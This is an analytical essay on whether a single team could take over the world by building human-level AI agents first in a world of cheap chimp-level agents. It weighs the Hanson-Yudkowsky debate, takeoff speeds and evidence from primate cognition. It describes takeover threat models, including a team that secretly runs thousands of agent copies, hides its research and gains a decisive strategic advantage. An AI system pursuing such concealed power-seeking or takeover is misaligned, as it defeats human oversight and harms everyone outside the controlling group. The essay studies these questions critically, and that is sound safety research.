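# Could one team take over by building human-level AI first in a world full of cheap chimp-level agents?

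## The scenario, its terms and the argument in six premises

An AI takeover is an event in which an AI system, or the group that controls one, takes control of the world in a way that no rival can reverse. In the best-known accounts, a small project builds a machine that makes a sudden jump in ability by improving itself within days or weeks, and everyone else learns of it too late. Sceptics reply that technology seldom advances so suddenly, and that AI will progress step by step in full view. According to a less familiar argument, a takeover could happen even if AI does advance slowly and publicly. In this scenario, cheap software agents with about the abilities of a chimpanzee are already at work everywhere when one team builds agents with about the abilities of a person. That last step gives the team an advantage nobody can match in time.

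The obvious objection is that cheap agents also strengthen everyone else, so the first team's lead is small and brief. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the scenario's terms mean and how many separate claims the scenario contains.

### The world before and after the step

In the scenario, any firm or household can rent an AI agent, a program that takes actions towards a goal, for a few cents an hour. Agents file invoices, watch camera feeds and fix familiar software faults. A person chooses each task and steps in when something unusual happens. These agents are chimp-level, meaning that they are clearly less general than humans and are useful for some tasks but unable to do research or run complex plans unaided. The label refers only to an agent's level of general ability, not to how its software works. Real systems may not fit this scale well. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*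 (Yudkowsky, 2013), a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species, might still be disproportionately good at programming, much as chess programs excel at chess and little else. Such a system would blur the line between chimp-level and human-level agents, since programming is one of the skills used to improve AI.

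A human-level agent can do nearly all the mental work a capable person can do, including research. This definition is more demanding than some current definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human review, defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. It emphasizes measurable task performance over the autonomous pursuit of goals. The takeover scenario also requires autonomy, because its agents must complete long projects by themselves. The essay *Foom & Doom 1* offers a demanding test of this autonomy, in which an agent must write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help.

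An intermediate system is any AI system below human level that is already on sale or freely available when the first human-level agent appears. Chimp-level agents are the standard case, but the category also includes narrower tools and systems just short of human level.

The scenario also includes a local team, meaning a single project, company or laboratory that starts with a small share of the world's resources. Its research share, written *s*, is its fraction of the world's AI research effort. If a laboratory has *s* = 0.02, everyone else together has forty-nine times as much. The laboratory finds a design change that turns its chimp-level agents into human-level ones, and it starts by copying them. If it has 200 staff and enough computers to run 20,000 agents at once, it gains a hundred new researchers for every person it employs, without any hiring that outsiders could notice. Most of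 the copies work on AI software. Better software makes better agents, which improve the software further, in what is called the software feedback loop. Meanwhile, the team publishes nothing about it and keeps selling its old products.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, tells a similar story month by month, starting with the "stumbling agents" of mid-2025. In it, the fictional company OpenBrain keeps its strongest model for its own research and sells the public a cheaper, weaker one. But even the weaker model outperforms the company's typical employee, so outsiders have far better tools than chimp-level agents.

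The scenario ends in takeover only if the agents' gains add up to a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. Takeover requires using that advantage to gain lasting control, not just having it, and the term applies whether the team or its AI ends up in charge.

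### Where the argument comes from

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began the debate behind the scenario in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the posts in a book. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves a set of tools which in turn improve one another. UberTool keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

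Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would speed up the making of better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights, which a large community of builders and users supplies. He also listed factors that affect a winner's margin, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices, which widen it, and information leaks, which narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added other factors, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought such self-reinforcing gains explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Haggstrom (2013), reviewing the book, found both men open to being wrong. Hanson considered an intelligence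 explosion of Yudkowsky's kind quite unlikely, while Yudkowsky considered it reasonably likely unless civilisation collapsed first.

Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion, as Hanson records it in *Debating Yudkowsky*, was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a far larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had controlled of theirs. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, but this proves little because twenty fewer people voted the second time. Hanson thought the issue depended on how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the general architecture of thinking are. Two of the six reasons he attributes to Yudkowsky concern chimpanzees: humans have completely dominated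 them, and no chimpanzee can work as a scientist. Hanson credited human dominance to culture, and he thought it quite unlikely that an architectural discovery could take one team "from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks".

The version with chimp-level agents appears in a reader's comment under *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), a thread on the discussion site LessWrong. The commenter grants that AI capability rises gradually and in public, but argues that a local group needs only to get from chimp-level to human-level agents before anyone else does. If the two levels are close together, a single group might manage that in secret. The commenter compares this to evolution, which made humans by giving their ancestors a little extra capacity that eventually mattered a great deal. The commenter adds that the team would not have to develop a human culture itself, because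 it would make the "humans", give them cheap computing power, and let them develop the culture.

The commenter bases one step of this reasoning on the reading that Hanson "seems to agree" that human-level agents that are cheap to run would bring a local takeover. Hanson does not concede this in his own summary, where he describes the advantages of silicon and self-modifying code as open to all competing AI teams.

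Yudkowsky's 2013 report makes a similar argument. It uses a number *k*, by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction, for the return on investing intelligence in more intelligence. If *k* is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one and progress dies out. If *k* is slightly above 1, growth speeds up across the whole economy and no single AI matters much. If *k* is far above 1, the first system to reach that point pulls far ahead. In his "extremely local" scenario, the leaders keep their research secret and a seven-day lead over a rival grows into a huge technological gap. The report discusses chimpanzees there because early humans pulled ahead of them, and it doesn't consider rivals who own cheap chimp-level agents. The six-premise argument below is therefore a reconstruction, and the 2011 comment is its closest precursor.

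Two later works defined takeoff speed in different ways. Bostrom defined takeoff as the passage from human-level intelligence to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He argued that a faster takeoff makes it more likely that one project gains a decisive strategic advantage. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* uses economic growth instead. It calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would involve faster world economic growth than any on record. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay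 after Yudkowsky had commented on it live.

This idea is still current. *Foom & Doom 1* starts from a world that already uses very impressive language models and posits a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet found. It argues that if turning that discovery into a powerful system takes very little further research, takeoff would be extremely sharp and local even without self-improvement, and one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone had deployed a system of its kind.

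### The six premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A small step in design takes agents from chimp level to human level, and it brings a very large gain in ability.
2. One local team can take that step before anyone else.
3. Cheap intermediate systems do not let the rest of the world keep pace with the team.
4. The team stays alone at human level for long enough to use its agents.
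5. Its agents gain much more ability during that time.
6. The ability they reach is enough to prevail against a world armed with intermediate systems.

Therefore the first team, or its AI, can take over.

The 2011 comment has material for the first five. It has none for the sixth, where it leans on Hanson's supposed agreement.

The argument needs every premise. If the first is false, the last step is either long, so a small team has no special chance of finishing it early, or worth little, so human-level agents are one more product on the market. If the second is false and several teams reach human level together, the outcome moves towards what Yudkowsky calls an extremely global takeoff, in which many projects trade improvements and none can pull far ahead of the others.

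The third premise has to overcome Hanson's objection that the team must improve faster than the whole world, not just faster than the next laboratory. The chimpanzee comparison is also weakest here. A participant in the LessWrong thread recalled Yudkowsky's figure that a human mind run on a computer might do 2,500 years of thinking in eight hours, a speed-up of roughly 2.7 million. The participant asked whether it was obvious that 2,500 years of chimp thinking would yield nothing interesting or dangerous. Another pointed out that chimpanzees do not pass insights from one generation to the next, and wondered what would happen if they could. Software agents can store what they learn and pass it on, so a world full of them may be much better equipped than a world full of apes.

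Premises 4 and 5 have to be judged together. The lead is the time between the first team reaching a given capability and the next team reaching it. If the agents' ability, on some agreed measure, doubles every *d* days and the lead lasts *L* days, the first team's ability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) before the next team arrives. A seven-day lead multiplies ability by 128 if it doubles every day, but adds only about 5 per cent if it doubles every ninety days. How long a lead is "long enough" therefore depends on the doubling time. One participant in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* thought that four years, the gap between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests, would be a very long time for a local intelligence explosion. The same participant noted that software is easier to steal, and that Hanson's arguments do not apply to nation-states, which start with a large share of the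 world's research resources and keep secrets better. The chances of a state project of that size need a separate estimate, because it is not a local team.

Even very able agents might not be enough for one team to take over, because they would face armies, courts and the owners of power stations and chip factories, all with automated help of their own. The argument therefore needs a separate sixth premise that compares the agents with everyone else, since the fifth compares them only with their earlier selves.

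The first and fourth premises are also in tension. Yudkowsky compares human intelligence to icing on the cake of chimpanzee intelligence, and says he would be surprised if engineers could make so much cake and then fail at a little icing. That supports the first premise, but a step that is easy for one team is probably easy for the next, which weakens the fourth. Yudkowsky's answer is that the first team could advance too quickly for a rival to catch up, so the argument relies more on rapid gains after the last step if that step is easy. In an example he calls too extreme to be plausible, a simple trick produces superintelligence within five seconds, and a rival is unlikely to find the same trick in that time.

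The argument also needs all six premises to hold, which is less likely than the individual premises may suggest. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, taking the earlier ones as true, should give all six together about a 26 per cent chance. At 90 per cent each, the figure is 53 per cent. A low figure would mean that this argument does not establish takeover, though takeover could still happen another way, such as through a government project or several AI systems acting together.

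### Gradual, public and evenly shared progress

Sceptics often reject the conclusion because they expect AI to come slowly. A post on the economics site Econlib, announcing the free e-book of the debate, predicted that superintelligence, if it came at all, would come "in a gradual and decentralized manner". This combines two separate forecasts, that development will be gradual and that it will be spread among many groups.

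Progress is gradual when it contains no discontinuity, meaning a single step equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. It is public when outsiders know what the best systems can do, even if they don't know how to build them. It is evenly shared when the next team is never far behind the first, which depends on diffusion, the spread of a capability to other developers and users by sale, publication, copying, theft or independent discovery. Hanson later said, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that progress in AI is unlikely to be "lumpy" enough for human-level AI to arrive without much warning. But advance warning does not determine who will have it first. Sarma and colleagues likewise treat the speed of diffusion and the speed of capability gain as separate points of dispute.

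A slow, public approach to human level does not by itself contradict any of the six premises. The first compares the size of a design change with the size of its effect and does not specify a date. The second and fourth are about who reaches human level first and when the next team follows. Even a smooth graph of the world's best system each year does not show who owns that system or how far behind the other teams are. The rest of the argument is about events after the step. Bostrom's takeoff also begins only at human level, so a fast takeoff could follow decades of slow progress.

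Christiano's definition of slow takeoff also allows this scenario, since chimp-level agents could double world output in four years and a single team could still take the last step afterwards. His reasons for expecting a slow takeoff fit it less well. He expects weaker AI systems to have radically transformed the world before anyone builds powerful AGI, and systems that can do this would give real strength to the team's rivals. This challenges premises 3 and 6, because a defender of the argument cannot consistently claim that chimp-level agents are useful enough to double the world economy but useless to the rest of the world for research or defence.

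Evenly shared progress contradicts the argument outright, since it leaves no team alone at human level for long. In Yudkowsky's example from economics, China was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia at about 3, because a country that is behind can cheaply import knowledge others have already produced. Early humans kept pulling away from chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. He expected AI projects to behave more like the species than the countries, mainly because he expected very large returns on self-improvement. But he acknowledged that open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing their algorithms, and said that this and Hanson's arguments had moved him significantly towards taking shared progress seriously.

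## What the gap between chimpanzees and humans shows

The first premise requires that a small change in design can bring a very large gain in ability. The evidence for this comes mainly from comparing humans with chimpanzees. Humans run the planet, and chimpanzees survive in the forests and sanctuaries that humans leave them. If a modest change to an ape's brain made that difference, a modest change to a chimp-level agent might make a similar one. But researchers disagree about what changed, and the size of the step for AI depends on the answer.

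### Three times the brain

The common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos lived around six million years ago, according to *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*. The human brain is now about three times the size of a great ape's. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts it at some 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception, language and planning. *The elephant brain in numbers* estimates, without a direct count, that the chimpanzee cortex has about 8 billion, so humans have only about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees on these figures. In one study of human brains, the counts ranged from 7.2 to 14.4 billion, with the lowest falling below the chimpanzee estimate. The overlap may come from different counting methods, but it is a reason to doubt that the number of neurons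 fully explains the gap between the species.

Humans have more neurons than chimpanzees, but they do not seem to have a new kind of brain. Neuroscientists compare species using scaling rules, which describe how brain mass, volume and number of neurons increase together from small animals to large ones. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain fits the known rules for primates and is remarkable only for its total number of neurons. But the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and self-control, makes up nearly 30 per cent of the human neocortex and 17 per cent of the chimpanzee's. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* takes those figures from the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, who worked in the early twentieth century.

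A few genetic changes might be enough to grow the larger human brain. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* cites work on organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. One phase in the division of the cells that produce neurons lasted 17.5 hours in human tissue and 12.8 hours in chimpanzee tissue. Human pregnancies are also about three weeks longer. The paper suggests that small differences in when and how strongly genes are active could account for part of the growth. The change in design therefore looks small, even though the amount of tissue tripled.

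### What apes and small children can do

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and had grown up in close contact with people. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved or choosing the larger of two amounts. Six concerned other individuals, such as working out what an experimenter was trying to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have outperformed the apes by about the same margin on both kinds of task.

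| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Fetching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Social tasks, average | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and were far ahead on the social ones. Their lead was greatest in social learning, where a child or ape watched someone solve a problem and then tried to do the same. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special early skills for learning from others, and that most of what adults can do grows out of those skills through language, teaching and school. Michael Tomasello, who worked on the study, and Henrike Moll later reported that the data contained no general factor, meaning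 that individuals who did well on some tasks did not tend to do well on all of them (Tomasello and Moll, 2010).

The averages make the result look clearer than it is. The social-learning score is based on three trials but makes up a third of the social average. Without it, the children's lead over chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The children also beat the apes on three of the four tasks about cause and effect, and Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans might be especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Later experiments also provide evidence of more social insight in chimpanzees. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes chimpanzees that looked towards where a person wrongly believed an object was, although the chimpanzees knew it had gone.

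A more serious problem is that the tests may not measure brain power finely enough. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and found results largely comparable to those of the apes. A macaque's whole brain has about 6.4 billion neurons, fewer than the estimate for a chimpanzee's cortex alone. If brains that different get similar scores, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers does not prove that their general abilities are equal. The children were also years from maturity, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Human adults would easily outscore chimpanzees on the physical tasks too, but adults have had decades of culture as well as a mature brain, and no ethical experiment could separate the two effects.

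### Yudkowsky's inference

Yudkowsky uses the gap to argue about which designs are possible. Natural selection adds relatively few genes to an animal and keeps those that help it leave descendants in its environment. None of our ancestors had more children because they understood metallurgy or nuclear physics. Yet brains that natural selection shaped for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people later mastered both. He concludes that there must be a fairly small change that lets a mind suited to a chimpanzee's problems solve problems far outside them. By his rough estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery but less than a tenth of the human effect on the environment.

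One case is enough for this argument to show that such a change is possible, but not to estimate how likely AI developers are to find one or how many useful designs they would build on the way. The argument also depends on the brain change having produced the gain. Yudkowsky supported this in 2011 by pointing out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common underlying ability that a better design might raise. Hanson replied that the pattern could come from clever people marrying one another, from tasks that draw on each other, or from a general difference in brain chemistry. None of these explanations requires clever people to have a brain design that others lack.

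### Culture and its threshold

Hanson, who credits human dominance to culture, accepts that chimpanzees have culture too. But humans had language, which made their culture more precise and easier to carry from place to place. They also had free hands and wider ranges, so they had more use for what they learned. Hanson argues that culture gives only minor benefits until it has enough support from advantages like these, and then the benefits grow quickly. A slightly better imitator gains little in a group that knows nothing worth imitating. Once a group adds discoveries faster than it loses them, each generation starts ahead of the last, and the rest of the gap can be explained without a powerful new brain design.

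Hanson also argues that whatever first set humans apart made the number who could live off the land grow faster, without immediately raising that number. He sees the same pattern in the farming and industrial revolutions, and infers that any improvement in the brain must have worked mainly by helping innovations spread.

He also explains that chimpanzees gained nothing from the human advance because they could neither copy humans nor complement them well enough to benefit. Peoples who came late to farming or industry still made large gains, because they could copy the pioneers. He thinks chimpanzees don't hold even simple jobs in human society for an ordinary reason, which is that people have domesticated only a tiny fraction of animal species. Most animals refuse to take orders even when they are clever enough to understand them. By contrast, developers build chimp-level AI agents to take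 orders, so firms can put them to work in ways that nobody could manage with an ape.

A defender of the first premise can accept most of this, because a threshold is a point at which a small change has a large effect. The AI researcher Richard Ngo illustrates this with numbers in his post *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, drawing on experiments by Lewis and Laland. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. The skill then passes along a chain of 1/(1 − *p*) learners on average, counting the one who gets it wrong. That is ten learners at 90 per cent accuracy, twenty at 95 per cent and a hundred at 99 per cent. Apes whose copying improved slightly could therefore have gone fairly quickly from losing their inventions to keeping them. In that case a small step did produce a large gain, and Yudkowsky was wrong only about the mechanism.

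The culture account still changes the premise, because it implies that the gain comes some time after the step to human-level ability. Humans left Africa and began to spread around the world about 60,000 years ago, according to *The cultural evolution of technology*, but farming is only about 10,000 years old. People with essentially modern brains therefore lived for tens of thousands of years without farming, cities or writing. If human-level agents followed the same pattern, the team's knowledge would first grow faster and only later become large. The wait could be far shorter for software, but the team would still have to keep its lead while its knowledge accumulated, and its rivals, unlike chimpanzees, could copy whatever they managed to see.

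Researchers are also unsure how sharp the threshold was. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, argue that the apes humans evolved from already depended moderately on culture for their tools, so the change was one of degree. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, an essay on the same debate, warns against inferring the causes of human success from people alive today, because genes and culture have shaped each other for perhaps ten thousand generations. A trait that looks like the origin of that success, such as children's talent for absorbing knowledge, may be one of its results.

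### What natural selection did not reward

Christiano makes a different objection in *Takeoff Speeds*. Chimpanzees are nearly useless at science and technology, but natural selection never favoured skill at either. A chimpanzee's success depends little on the abilities that made humans powerful, so it would be no surprise if simple changes could greatly improve those abilities. Traits like these can change very fast once selection starts to favour them. Selection also cannot favour a skill because it will help distant descendants. It acts mostly on individuals, who gain little by passing on knowledge even when the group gains a great deal.

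AI developers select for usefulness all the time, and Christiano concludes that "progress in usefulness is much more likely to be linear", by which he means smooth. On this view, a real chimpanzee is a poor guide to a chimp-level agent. A system with a chimpanzee's resources, designed for office work or programming, could be worth a great deal, and a human-level agent would then be an improvement on a good product. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes the same point, that someone trying to produce human-like success could probably make agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat worse.

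Yudkowsky grants that ability should rise along a different curve when designers aim at generality, but he sees no reason to assume that the curve must be smooth. A widely capable design exists whether or not natural selection was aiming at it, and developers may find it before their weaker systems have had time to change the economy. Neither man knows the curve's shape. Christiano gives a reason why the biological jump might not recur, but that jump, which Yudkowsky relies on, is the only example of its kind.

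Ngo argues that Christiano's reply depends on two conditions. First, there must have been simple changes that would have made apes much better at accumulating culture, since otherwise natural selection had no easy improvements to miss. Second, AI developers must keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to their own systems. Ngo is 50 per cent confident in the first condition and 30 per cent confident in the second, though he says both are very hard to define properly. He does not multiply these figures, but if they are independent probabilities, the reply has about a 15 per cent chance of holding. A reader commenting on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* objects that the simple changes must have existed, because humans did evolve. If so, the reply depends only on the second condition.

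Ngo's doubt about the apes comes from the absence of anything like language in other animals, for which he considers three explanations. He gives 40 per cent to the possibility that advanced culture is of little use to animals with weaker memory, reasoning and social skills, because errors destroy what they learn. He gives 45 per cent to the possibility that culture would have been useful but natural selection did not favour it, because a lone speaker gains nothing from language and listeners need some protection against lies. This second explanation fits Christiano's view best, although altruism faced similar obstacles and still evolved, probably by starting among relatives. Ngo gives the remaining 15 per cent to the possibility that culture is too complex for such animals to acquire. The first and third explanations, which together get 55 per cent, both allow a sudden advance even when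 somebody is selecting for the right thing, because one skill becomes useful or attainable only after others are in place.

Ngo recalls that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book criticizing them. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it could transform the fortunes of chimpanzees. Developers using modern methods could miss something because an automatic training process sets the details of a neural network, and they understand those details poorly. They may also be unable to specify the ability they want, so they will train for whatever is easy to measure and hope the rest follows, as it did under natural selection.

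Computing power could increase the effect of such an oversight. If ideas and computing power can substitute for each other, steady growth in computing smooths out the irregular arrival of ideas. If each makes the other more valuable, an idea that arrives late finds far more computing power available and produces a bigger jump. Ngo leans towards the second possibility for recent AI, though without much confidence. It is the best case for the first premise in this exchange, because it explains how a small change could have a large effect even in an industry that is trying hard to improve. However, more researchers and more money make it less likely that a simple and powerful idea stays undiscovered for long. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He also concedes that people can fill in for the skills an AI lacks, whereas a wild animal must do everything for itself,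 which makes partial progress more valuable in AI than in apes.

### Individuals or groups

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, doubts that humans owe their success to superior individuals and suggests that groups with language might explain it better. In its review, the group considers the argument from human evolution weak for now. The argument would be stronger if someone showed that individual humans are radically better than apes on particular mental measures, and that this superiority explains human success more than the new ability to share innovations does. The toddler study provides the first kind of evidence only for social skills, and chiefly for learning from others.

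Scientists who study human evolution are similarly divided. Some accounts hold that cleverer individuals invented more and mastered harder ideas, while others hold that accurate social learning let culture accumulate (Stout and Hecht, 2017). The two explanations may not be separable. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran and Bornean orangutans living in zoos. The Sumatran orangutans, whose species is more sociable in the wild, were better at solving problems on their own. This fits the idea that a species with more chances to learn from others also evolves better individual minds, although two species can differ for many reasons.

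An obvious objection to AI Impacts' argument is that the team would run many agents. A lone person could not build a rocket, but the laboratory in the earlier example can run 20,000 copies of its agent, which would form a group at once. AI Impacts replies that all software is cheap to copy, and that a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one already running on just as many machines. Copying therefore enlarges a jump only if one already exists.

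If groups explain the gap, chimp-level software agents are stronger than chimpanzees because they can store and share what they learn, and the last step to human level would start from greater ability. But the agents might still be poor at judging which shared notes are correct, and a large archive of mistakes would not help them much.

### What other animals add

If a scaled-up primate brain is so valuable, it is odd that larger animals did not evolve something similar long before humans did. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a written discussion from late 2021, the researcher Carl Shulman suggests, without claiming to settle the matter, that intelligence is less useful to an animal without hands or a varied diet. He starts from reported correlations between IQ and success at work, which are 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors and about 0.2 for simple manual labour. For elephants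 and killer whales he guesses 0.05 to 0.1, which would make intelligence several times less useful to them. But large animals can also support a large brain more easily. An elephant weighs about forty times as much as a person, although large animals use less energy per kilogram, which reduces this advantage.

Brain mass rises with the number of neurons to the power 1.6 in rodents and 1.1 in primates. Ten times as many neurons would make a rodent's brain about forty times heavier, but a primate's only about thirteen times heavier. Elephants' brains are two and a half times as heavy as ours and have three times as many neurons, but 98 per cent of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which probably helps to control the trunk. Shulman reads this as evidence that primates and birds had a hardware advantage, because they could add neurons with less extra brain mass, and he doubts that humans needed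 a special advance in software.

This matters for the first premise because developers can buy more hardware. Tripling both a model's size and its training data takes about nine times the computation. If the step from chimpanzees to humans was mostly an increase in size, a rival who saw the same step work in AI could repeat it with money and machines, without learning any secret. AI Impacts adds that if more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using huge amounts of it as they approached human level, and would have no reason to leave a cheap threefold increase until last.

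Shulman puts the correlation between people's brain volume and their mental ability at about 0.3 to 0.4, so volume accounts for only 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in ability. He leans towards the view that size, experience and what the animal is rewarded for explain the human case, as they do for trained AI models, but says the evidence is not conclusive. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the discussion, raised another difficulty for Yudkowsky. She understood him to place the crucial innovation far back, in an early primate or bird whose descendants' brains then scaled up well. The matching step in AI might then be the invention of neural networks or the method for training them, decades ago, and she asked why anyone should expect it in the future. A reader disputed her account of Yudkowsky's view and thought he still expected there to have been an important innovation between early human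 ancestors and modern people.

Yudkowsky says that AI may or may not pass through a chimpanzee stage, that chimps "are not very valuable", and that fully general thought compounds very quickly once it arrives. Shulman disagrees about the stage but largely agrees that progress would be fast after human level. He expects broadly human-level AI to lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year, after weaker systems have already produced a great deal of economic value. Shulman also said that a sharp break in AI's measured progress at programming or competition mathematics would count in Yudkowsky's favour if it came from one local discovery rather than greater spending.

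### An AI that starts with the library

Suppose Hanson is right that culture is the whole explanation. Apes at the threshold were then stuck, because their group knew too little for better learners to gain much, and they learned too poorly for useful knowledge to build up. An AI trained on the internet and digitised books does not face this threshold. It begins with the results of tens of thousands of years of culture, and its developers have rewarded it from the start for using them. Copying errors also nearly vanish, because computers duplicate files and trained networks almost perfectly, and the chain of 1/(1 − *p*) learners grows without limit as *p* approaches 1.

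Quintin Pope defends this view in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an essay against the idea that AI abilities will suddenly spread to many new areas, as human abilities did. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Culture made it possible to pass that learning on, a potential gain that Pope estimates at a factor of about a billion. AI developers also waste learning, because they usually train each new model from scratch. But each leading model uses several times more computation than the one before. If the factor is four, all the earlier models together used a quarter plus a sixteenth plus a sixty-fourth and so on, or a third of what the newest one uses. Perfect reuse would therefore add only a third more computation, far less than a factor of a billion.

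Deployed agents may leave a larger reserve of unused lessons, because millions of them could be learning something from each day's work and losing it when the task ends. The first design that kept and combined those lessons might improve abruptly. But the lessons would come from customers' tasks, so the firms with the most agents in use would have the best claim to them, and a small laboratory might have few to combine.

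An agent that understands everything in the library may still be unable to add to it. Research takes long chains of work in which an early mistake can ruin everything after it, so errors compound as they do in copying. Suppose a project has 100 steps, any error is fatal, and errors are independent. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time would finish 0.6 per cent of such projects unaided, while one that is right 99 per cent of the time would finish 37 per cent, about sixty times as many. If a person checks and corrects the work every ten steps, the gap is much smaller. The weaker agent gets through a block of ten without error 60 per cent of the time and the stronger one 90 per cent, so the stronger agent's success rate per block is only 1.5 times as high.

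The same improvement can therefore have modest value for an ordinary customer whose staff supervise the agents and enormous value for a laboratory that wants research done without supervision. This version of the first premise doesn't require an undiscovered secret of intelligence, and it fits a world in which useful agents are common and their value to most customers rises smoothly. Its weakest assumption is that the improvement needed is small. Going from 95 to 99 per cent accuracy means removing four out of every five errors, and the human case doesn't show whether that would take one clever change or years of ordinary work. Agents that notice and repair their own mistakes would also make the threshold less sharp, because they would finish more long projects at every level of accuracy.

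As the 2011 comment proposed, agents that can add to knowledge can develop a culture of their own. Early humans developed theirs while chimpanzees had almost none. The team's agents, however, would start with the same written knowledge as every rival's agents, so at first their only advantage would be what they had added to it.

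## Whether one team could make the last step alone

The second premise is that a local team can build human-level agents by itself while everyone else still has chimp-level agents. This is stronger than the claim that some team will be first, which must be true if anyone builds them. How likely the second premise is to be true depends largely on how many separate discoveries the last step takes.

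Suppose fifty teams of equal size work in secret, and each is equally likely to make any given discovery first. If the step takes one discovery, one team will make it before the others. If it takes two, the chance that the same team makes both first is 2 per cent, and with three it falls to 0.04 per cent. Publishing the discoveries would do little to help one team make the step alone, because although each team would only have to make the last discovery itself, so would every rival. This calculation leaves out the possibility that one discovery helps the team that made it to make the next, which Yudkowsky's case relies on heavily.

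### Architecture and content

Hanson describes how such a chain of discoveries could work if many powerful insights into thinking in general remain undiscovered, and if using one means rebuilding the mind around it. A team would find one of these insights and build an AI around it. The AI would then search for more insights more efficiently than all the other teams combined, even if those teams shared their results. Each time it found one, it would restructure itself and continue the search. It might know almost nothing at the start, but after a few weeks it would know more than the rest of the world combined.

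The insights in this scenario concern architecture, the general design by which a system learns and reasons. A system's ability also depends on content, what it has learned about particular subjects. One team might find a better architecture all at once, but content usually builds up through the work of many people.

Besides the comparison with chimpanzees and the pattern in mental tests, Yudkowsky gave three reasons to expect undiscovered architectural insights. One is that people make many specific reasoning errors, which suggests that a better design could avoid them. Hanson answered that any mind must trade accuracy against speed and cost, and that it is unclear how much these errors harm people's ordinary choices. He also expected cheaper computing to make artificial minds more reliable without a new architecture.

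Yudkowsky also pointed to the invention of science, a single method that brought progress in many fields. Hanson replied that science required a large enough community in regular contact, that people had probably tried something similar before on too small a scale, and that nobody's brain had to change. Scientists also published their findings, which spread the benefits widely, so science is a poor model for an insight that one team keeps to itself. Yudkowsky also observed that researchers who aim at AGI concentrate on architecture and share little content. Hanson considered this weak evidence because those researchers were a small minority. Most AI researchers collected small insights, and universities discouraged the large projects needed to combine them.

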